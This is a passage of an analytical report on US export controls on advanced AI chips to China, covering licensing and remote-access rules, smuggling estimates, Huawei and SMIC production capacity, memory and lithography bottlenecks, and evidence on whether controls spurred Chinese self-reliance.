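After a summit with President Xi Jinping in late 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed. The licensing rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new one to fit just under the limits.

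Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay American orders. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, so H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. The government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive there, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

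According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why or saying whether it would resume.

Beijing had already restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 of the chips each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. At an assumed $25,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, several times what Nvidia sold in the quarter. Beijing therefore caused part of China's shortage of good accelerators in late 2026 by choice, through import restrictions much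 like those in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model.

### Stockpiles, intermediaries and smuggling

Chinese companies have usually had some warning of new rules. Huawei bought chips heavily before the September 2020 deadline, and Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the months before the December 2024 rule. A stockpile of HBM runs down as accelerators are built, because each stack goes into only one, but a lithography machine can make chips for many years if its owner can get parts and repairs.

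Huawei also obtained chips from TSMC after 2020 without appearing as the customer. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a processor that TSMC had made. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order matched the processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors and that Huawei had all of them. That would be enough for about a million Ascend 910C accelerators, which use two each. Any estimate of Chinese chip production has to exclude these processors because TSMC made them.

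In January 2025 the Commerce Department told foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. A November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is not on an approved list.

Smugglers have brought in finished accelerators too. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some under a made-up brand name. The total is harder to establish. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. The estimate relies on the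 firm's own data and can't be checked against public records. Chips that could report their location would reduce the need for such estimates.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could use chips without smuggling them by training a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia or Thailand. This was legal until November 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*. The chips never entered China, so controls on exports to China did not stop anyone there from using them.

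In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the replacement took a year and a half. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

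The replacement came on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, described it as bringing the rules on remote use into line with those on physical shipments. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries.

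Computing counts as significant above a combined TPP of 12 million. For H200s that works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Chinese companies can still rent a few hundred chips for modest projects, but developers train leading models on many thousands. An operator cannot split a large customer's chips across several buildings to stay under the limit, because the rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one. It also covers chips exported for a permitted purpose and later rented to a Chinese customer. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

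The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts are also exempt. This exemption may be hard to police, since the same chips can also train other kinds of model. Enforcement will depend heavily on suppliers knowing who their customers' customers are.

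### Why the rule came in November 2026

The Commerce Department was working on such a rule well before November. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said officials might share a version with industry as soon as September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported the rule could help the department answer its critics.

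Those critics grew louder after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the week before the rule. According to McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, he had admitted to an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of selling Chinese firms remote access to chips. US officials reportedly suspected her of spying for China, which Beijing has denied. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule for the Commerce Department, which was accused of ignoring smuggling. Trump was also leaving for a meeting with Xi, and Reuters notes that he often takes tough action on technology before such meetings.

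According to Nanos, Patel and Sherman, Huang was back in charge by 4 December, but they expected Congress to pass further restrictions and did not expect the old policy to return.

### What China stands to lose

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips in overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The institute made this forecast before the rule existed, and China should lose less than that if Washington grants licences, or if companies use the exemptions or evade the rule.

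Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timetable for training Tencent's next models. Alibaba said a day later that the rule might affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the effects. These were predictions, because existing data centres still had most of their 90 days left. But a listed company has little reason to alarm shareholders, so Lau's statement is fairly good evidence that Tencent relied on rented chips and could not quickly replace them at home.

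Beijing objected immediately. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry asked for talks and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). One day after the memory and equipment rule of December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. This time Beijing may have reason to wait, because the trade truce between the two countries is due to end in January 2027, when public comments on the rule also close.

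## What can Huawei, SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers produce now?

Chinese companies can now carry out every step in making an AI accelerator, but several steps still depend on foreign machines, parts or memory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, while Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's will supply less than 4 per cent as much compute.

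### Who designs the chips

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which contains two large processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer). In 2026 Huawei moved to the Ascend 950, which has two smaller dies and comes in two versions. The 950PR is designed for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT has the faster memory needed to generate the answer.

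The 950 has less total processing performance than the 910C it replaces. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Huawei plans to launch its next chips, the 960DT and 960PR, in the first and third quarters of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960DT, the training version, is due three quarters earlier than previously planned (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

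Other Chinese companies design accelerators. Cambricon's are popular with ByteDance, and Alibaba has its own Zhenwu line. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese AI compute production. The smaller designers compete with Huawei for scarce memory.

### Printing fine lines with DUV machines

SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on a process called N+3, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Density is a better way to compare processes than node names, since analysts describe N+3 as 5 to 7 nanometres.

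SMIC has no EUV machines, only DUV ones. The best of these use immersion lithography, in which a thin layer of water over the wafer focuses the light more sharply, but the lines they can print in one exposure are still too far apart. SMIC therefore uses multipatterning, which divides the pattern for a layer between two or more masks. It prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, applies a new coating and then prints the missing lines in the gaps.

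Each extra lithography pass takes up machine time and adds coating, etching, cleaning and inspection. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

Each pass must also line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and small losses add up. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that multipatterning adds 30 steps and each leaves 99 per cent of the dies intact:

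0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

About a quarter of the dies would be lost to the extra steps alone.

Defects do the most harm to large dies, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. SMIC does not publish its yields, but Epoch AI works through an example in which 70 per cent of Huawei's phone processors, at 137 square millimetres each, come out working. If defects fall at random, yield drops exponentially with area:

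yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area)

A 70 per cent yield on the phone processor implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, about 18 per cent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35 per cent of the 950's dies, which are about 400 square millimetres. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce over three times as many good ones. This probably explains why Huawei accepted a weaker chip in the 950. TSMC had made many of the 910C's dies, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

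### How many wafers China can process

Nikkei reported that China wanted to raise its output of advanced chips from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (February 2026). Some of Nikkei's sources said Beijing hoped to add another 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware gives the 100,000 as a monthly figure, which is how the industry normally counts output.

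*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) gave a much higher estimate for SMIC alone, with capacity of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Nikkei reported output rather than capacity, and a new factory can take a long time to reach full output. Even so, the two sources' starting figures differ by more than a factor of two, and neither figure comes from SMIC.

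Hua Hong, a foundry that used to make older types of chips, has joined SMIC in making advanced ones, and several plants linked to Huawei are preparing to do the same. One of the Huawei-linked companies, PengXinWei, runs pilot production lines for Huawei's chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, spending $7.3 billion, up from almost nothing in 2022.

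Accelerators need surprisingly few of these wafers. Huawei reportedly aims to make about 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026. A standard wafer holds roughly 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 35 per cent about 50 work, enough for 25 chips, or 20 if a fifth of the chips fail in packaging:

750,000 ÷ 20 = 37,500 wafers a year, or about 3,100 a month

If the yield were a fifth as high, Huawei would still need fewer than 16,000 wafers a month. That is within even Nikkei's low figure for current output, but phone processors and other companies' chips also need wafers.

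### Memory is the tighter limit

Huawei cannot finish most of its accelerators without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies had obtained about 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of the US controls and their enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

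China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. A new line takes months to produce finished memory, so Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 Ascends in 2026.

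Huawei worked around the shortage by giving the 950PR slower memory, which it describes as HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper kind that CXMT already makes in large amounts. One reason is that a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. The 950PR can hold as much data as the 910C but moves it only half as fast.

Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT, which needs the faster memory, by 60 per cent and blamed a shortage of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

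### Packaging and stacked chips

Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign companies for decades, so packaging is one of China's stronger steps in chipmaking. Huawei's plans depend heavily on it. The Ascend 970, due in 2028, is supposed to be four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process will increase density by only about 20 per cent. Most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and larger packages are more likely to fail.

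Huawei also wants to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first partly stacked phone chip, in 2026, has 54 per cent more transistors per unit area. Stacking is much harder for an accelerator, because larger dies are more likely to be defective and both dies in a stack have to work. In Epoch AI's example, 70 per cent of small phone dies work, so about half of the stacks made from them would work (0.7 × 0.7), compared with only about 1 per cent of stacks made from dies of 800 square millimetres. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend accelerator until 2030, while Nvidia will reportedly stack its own, denser dies in 2028.

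### Why the production figures disagree

Published figures for Chinese output count different things. Some are wafers, some are dies, and some are finished chips with memory attached.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | AI chips made by China | 2025 | US Commerce Department, June 2025 |
| 805,000 | Finished Ascends | 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 |
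| Up to 1 million | Ascend dies | 2025 | Gulf News, September 2025 |
| 600,000 | Finished 910Cs, planned | 2026 | Gulf News, September 2025 |
| 1.6 million | Ascend dies, planned | 2026 | Gulf News, September 2025 |
| 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that Chinese HBM could support | 2026 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 |
| 750,000 | Finished 950PRs, target | 2026 | Tom's Hardware, 2026 |
| 1.5 million | Finished Ascends of all types | 2026 | Epoch AI, 2026 |

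Some of these fit together. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* described plans for 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 of a new chip with four:

600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1.6 million dies

The estimates for 2026 rose from under a million chips to 1.5 million mainly because Huawei put slower memory in half of them. Patel and colleagues had considered that option but thought chips with slower memory were unsuitable for leading models.

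The figures for 2025 are harder to reconcile. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's chips that year needed almost 1.5 million dies, well above the one million reported in Gulf News. The Commerce Department's much lower estimate may cover only processors made in China and exclude those made by TSMC. The eight-month production cycle also complicates comparisons, because many chips sold in 2026 started as wafers in 2025.

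### One Ascend and one Nvidia chip

The fairest match for Nvidia's B300 is the 950DT, because both have fast memory. These are Epoch AI's figures:

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 4-bit numbers | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory speed | 4 TB per second | 8 TB per second |
| Connection to other chips | 1.0 TB per second | 0.9 TB per second |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |
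| Speed per dollar | 0.10 teraflops | 0.34 teraflops |
| Chips in one tightly linked system | up to 8,192 | 72 |

The B300 does almost seven times as much arithmetic but moves data only twice as fast. It also costs about twice as much, so a buyer who mainly needs memory speed would get about the same value from either company.

The 950DT has slightly faster memory than Nvidia's H100 of 2022 but processes 8-bit numbers about half as fast. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, which is hard to reconcile with its specifications because it uses the same processor dies as the 950DT and has slower memory. In practice, Huawei's chips probably fall further behind Nvidia's than their specifications suggest, because programmers get less out of Huawei's software.

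### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips with optical cables and reaches about 300 petaflops, while Nvidia's system of 72 GB200 chips reaches about 180 on the same kind of arithmetic. But Huawei's system uses nearly four times as much electricity, according to Tom's Hardware, or more than twice as much per calculation. This is less of a burden in China than it would be elsewhere, because McGuire considers China equal or superior to the United States in electricity.

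The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips. Nvidia's 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed at once, but Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips. The SuperPoD connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, while data for a distant chip passes through shared links that can become congested.

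The system's performance therefore depends heavily on the type of work. Many recent AI models consist of many small parts called "experts", only a few of which process each fragment of text. Huawei's design is well suited to spreading these experts over many chips, because the messages between them are tiny. It is much less suited to programs that constantly move large amounts of data across the whole system, and Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well it runs them.

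Big systems also use up scarce chips. The 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would fill 39 full-sized SuperPoDs. The company says it has shipped more than 1,000 smaller systems to over 370 customers, but not how many chips they contain. It also says its largest clusters can hold a million processors, but that is the number the network could support. Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill only one and a half such clusters.

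### China's total compute

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million to about 23 million. If Huawei makes 80 per cent of China's AI compute, the country's total is about 1.1 million, or 5 per cent of Nvidia's. Nvidia sells worldwide, but American companies also get accelerators from other designers, such as Google and AMD, so this is not a direct comparison of China with the United States.

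Even these totals overstate what China can manufacture, because many of the chips use foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use stockpiled Samsung memory and HBM smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Together these are about a third of the chips but supply over two-fifths of the compute, because most are 910Cs, which are stronger than the 950 on this measure. Without them, Huawei would make about half a million H100-equivalents, roughly 2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

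China can use more compute than it makes because it has also bought, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. If Nanos, Patel and Sherman's estimate of the restricted Nvidia chips in China is right, those chips probably provide at least as much compute as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, but it could still provide a lot of compute. According to McGuire, the largest AI data centre operating in December 2025 had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. Huawei's 2026 output could fill three data centres of that size.

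### What China still imports

SMIC prints its advanced chips on machines from ASML. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that Chinese companies had stockpiled before the restrictions, and China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban servicing of the immersion DUV machines at SMIC and four other Chinese companies and press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese factories have been preparing by using independent engineers and second-hand parts.

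Chinese equipment makers have done well in steps other than lithography. They supplied 35 per cent of the equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. Their share passed 40 per cent in etching and in depositing thin films, but it was only 18 per cent in lithography, mostly in machines for older chips and packaging. Chinese factories must now buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, so those suppliers will be able to sell even mediocre machines.

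In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had started making one of the industry's key machines. According to James, it is an immersion DUV machine that can make 7-nanometre chips with multipatterning. The maker, Shanghai Aishengna, plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers around 130 a year. The first machines are for testing rather than volume production. The Financial Times compared an earlier version, which SMIC has been testing since 2025, to an ASML model from 2008.

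Many of the critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production. The machine SMIC is testing also has lenses from the German company Zeiss, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites a Financial Times report. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so China can hardly rely on a steady supply. Huawei is trying to organise a domestic alternative by investing in machine makers and getting chip factories to try their equipment.

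Materials are another weakness. Chinese producers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the light-sensitive coatings that the main kinds of DUV machine need, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. China could have its own lithography machines and still need Japanese chemicals to run them.

### How close is a Chinese EUV machine?

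In October 2026 the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). A prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen has produced EUV light since 2025, but as of August 2026 it had not printed anything on a wafer. Beijing wants the machine to make chips by 2028, though people involved told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

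That same October, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt light source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's sources produce around 600 watts. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a factory using Langdao Silex's would make very few chips. Langdao Silex says it made 90 per cent of the device from Chinese parts and expects to sell it within three to five years.

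In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that South Korean experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University said that China announced a DUV machine years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. He thinks such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

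The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on ASML's history. It compares the Shenzhen prototype with machines ASML was demonstrating in 2006 or 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC's first commercial chips made with EUV at 5 nanometres. Adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039 for equivalent Chinese chips. The same method gives 2033 to 2036 for large-scale use of Chinese DUV machines at 7 nanometres.

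One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast, and China has some advantages ASML lacked. It already knows which approach works, it has hired former ASML engineers, and AI could speed up the research. But ASML had suppliers that already led the world in lenses and lasers. If, in 2027, Aishengna delivers 20 machines and SMIC makes chips on them with decent yields, the mid-2030s forecast for DUV will look too late.

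### Will the gap close by 2030?

Epoch AI and McGuire expect shortages of memory and advanced equipment to keep Huawei far behind. Huawei and some investment analysts expect better packaging, larger systems and new factories to make up much of the difference.

| Year | Forecasts of a continuing gap | Forecasts and targets that imply catching up |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Nvidia's best chip is about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's; Huawei makes 2 per cent of Nvidia's compute even if it produces 4 million chips (McGuire) | Two Ascend 960 chips (AsiaOne); advanced output reaches 100,000 wafers by 2027 or early 2028 (TrendForce) |
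| 2028 | Chinese HBM supports just under 1 million H100-equivalents, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output (Epoch AI) | Ascend 970 at four times the speed of the 950 (Huawei); first chips from a Chinese EUV machine (Beijing's target) |
| 2030 | With very fast growth in memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028 (Epoch AI) | Fully Chinese DUV machines and an EUV machine not yet ready for commercial use (Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis); another 500,000 wafers of capacity (TrendForce) |

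The two sides partly measure different things. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, writes that the "effective gap is narrowing" because Huawei is improving whole systems through packaging, networking and software. Epoch AI mostly compares the chips' rated computing performance. It agrees that Huawei competes best in large systems, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that these systems make up for the weaker chips.

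Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's lead in total compute produced would narrow from nearly 200 times in 2026 to about 100 times in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from about three times to nine over the same period. More memory would therefore help Huawei less and less unless its processors also improved, which is difficult without EUV.

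The estimate of 1 per cent for 2028 probably understates what Huawei will make, because it leaves out smuggled memory and chips with slower memory, which account for half of Huawei's production in 2026. But Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would make only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

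Most of the plans for catching up are still only targets, and new wafer capacity alone would not end the memory shortage. The evidence therefore suggests that a large gap will remain until at least 2028. Forecasts for 2030 are much less certain, because by then CXMT could be making many times more HBM and Chinese lithography machines could be in regular use.

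## Did the controls cause China's push for self-reliance?

China began trying to make its own chips and chipmaking equipment years before the controls, but the controls may have enlarged that effort or sped it up. Chinese chip factories have bought far more domestic equipment since the controls began. Studies of individual firms have produced conflicting results on whether export controls made Chinese companies more inventive, partly because the studies cover different rules and kinds of firm.

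### What China had planned before the controls

The Chinese government's long-term science plan of 2006 called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology and launched state "mega projects" to achieve it. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and introduced Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade manufacturing in general, in 2015. In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell estimate that China has spent about $150 billion of public money on chips since then. The goal was for Chinese producers to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they reached only about 30 per cent.

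A September 2015 technical roadmap also set deadlines for chipmaking equipment, as listed in Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (CSIS, 2024). China was to produce immersion DUV lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Immersion machines went into production only in 2026, and the EUV machine may not make chips until 2030. Lithography, the technology that foreign governments have denied China the most, is therefore on or slightly behind a schedule that Beijing set before the denials. This makes it unlikely that the controls sped up China's work much, unless the original dates were so optimistic that China would have missed them by much more without the controls.

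State money also reached equipment makers early. In 2015 the national fund invested in AMEC, which makes etching machines. Allen also cites $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 for Naura, another large equipment maker. That support came before the controls on China as a whole but after the United States had put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List, so it is weaker evidence that state support preceded US controls.

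For decades before 2019, the United States had let China buy older chipmaking equipment while keeping the most advanced machines for allies, a practice openly described in a 2002 American policy review. Chinese planners therefore already had reason to worry about access when they made their plans in 2006 and 2015. Those plans show that the recent controls did not create the goal of self-reliance, but China might not have had the same goal if it had never been refused technology.

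### What changed after 2018

Chinese leaders' tone changed in April 2018, when the US government cut off sales of American chips to the telecoms company ZTE. Xi Jinping and other leaders treated the episode as proof that China needed to rely on itself, and the central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip industry.

Some companies acted before significant American controls applied to them. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began replacing its American equipment, a project that occupied more than 800 full-time staff at the company and its suppliers. It expected to be refused supplies and was preparing for that, much as governments do in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model. The company now wants 70 per cent of its equipment to be Chinese, but it still needs foreign machines for its advanced memory, according to Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets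 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

Most Chinese buyers had been much less willing to choose Chinese chips and equipment, despite decades of government pressure, because foreign products were usually better. Shivakumar and colleagues argue that the controls succeeded where this pressure had failed, because buyers now feared losing their foreign suppliers. Chinese equipment makers had only about 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls. Their share of installed machines rose from about 25 to 35 per cent in 2025 alone, as *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) also reports.

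The increase is smaller when measured by value. Chinese machines made up only about 23 per cent of spending on new equipment, according to the Korean newspaper article *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). Allen calculated a share of 9.6 per cent for 2023, and the research firm Bernstein estimated 15 per cent. If these figures are comparable, the share grew by at least half in about two years and may have more than doubled.

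Shivakumar and colleagues also write that the 35 per cent share beat a Made in China 2025 target of 30 per cent, though they accept that most of the gains were probably in machines for older chips. The 30 per cent target in the 2015 roadmap was for machines that make chips at 20 to 14 nanometres, while the 35 per cent share covers equipment of all kinds.

Factories placed the new orders partly because they feared being cut off, but they also had to meet the quota for domestic equipment. Chipmaking machines were also in short supply worldwide, according to the Korean article. Stockpiling may have made the shift to Chinese machines look more sudden than it was. Chinese factories bought so many foreign machines in 2023 and 2024 that they struggled to install them all. Once they cut back on foreign machines, the Chinese share of purchases would have risen even without extra Chinese sales.

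Nine of China's ten publicly traded chip-equipment makers still increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by between 13.9 and 49.1 per cent (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Their gross margins mostly did not improve, so guaranteed customers have not brought them the high profits that scarcity can produce. Chinese foundries have done better, filling their factories for older chips and raising prices, largely thanks to Chinese customers (Hsiao, 2026, *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*).

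The gains also vary by type of machine. Georgetown University's Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, found that in 2025 Chinese companies gained market share in etching, cleaning and deposition, and in ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts. They lost some share in all the main kinds of equipment for assembling, testing and packaging chips. The controls mostly target machines for making chips rather than packaging them, so this pattern fits the idea that denial shifts orders to home suppliers. But extra demand does little for companies that can't yet make the machines customers want, and lithography remains one of China's weakest areas despite facing some of the tightest controls.

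Research spending is harder to connect with the controls. Allen found that research budgets at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese equipment makers had grown very fast since 2015, but that growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the controls had set off a boom, one would expect growth to speed up. Allen suggests that enthusiasm for self-reliance was already near its peak by 2022, while the new rules cut equipment makers off from American parts and expertise. He also thinks stockpiling of foreign machines may have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones.

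He compares chips with solar cells and electric cars, two industries in which China advanced rapidly without American export controls. China now dominates the production of solar cells and the equipment for making them, some of which resembles simpler chipmaking equipment. So a Chinese industry can catch up without being denied foreign technology. Denial could still matter more in chips, where Chinese buyers could buy better foreign products and were slow to give them up.

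### Comparing firms before and after a rule

Economists try to isolate the effect of export controls with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much affected firms changed after a rule and subtract the change in similar firms that escaped it. Suppose the affected firms filed 10 patents a year before the rule and 16 afterwards, while the others went from 8 to 11:

(16 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 3

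The estimated effect is three patents a year. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the rule, but they cannot observe whether the groups would have continued to do so without it.

This assumption is risky when a government restricts an industry because it is important. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared American and allied chip companies affected by the October 2022 controls with unaffected ones. The affected companies raised their research spending by 68 per cent and the others by 27 per cent. The controls are unlikely to have caused the difference, because the affected companies also sold the products that AI data centres needed, and that market was booming. Comparisons using Chinese firms on the Entity List have the same problem,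 because Washington tends to list firms in the fields that Beijing most wants to support.

### The 2007 rule

The strongest evidence that denial stimulates innovation comes from an older and milder rule. In June 2007 the United States began to require licences for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. A draft from the previous year had covered 77 categories, but officials dropped 18 after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported goods in the 59 remaining categories with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped ones. The sample covered about 10,000 firms between 2000 and 2013.

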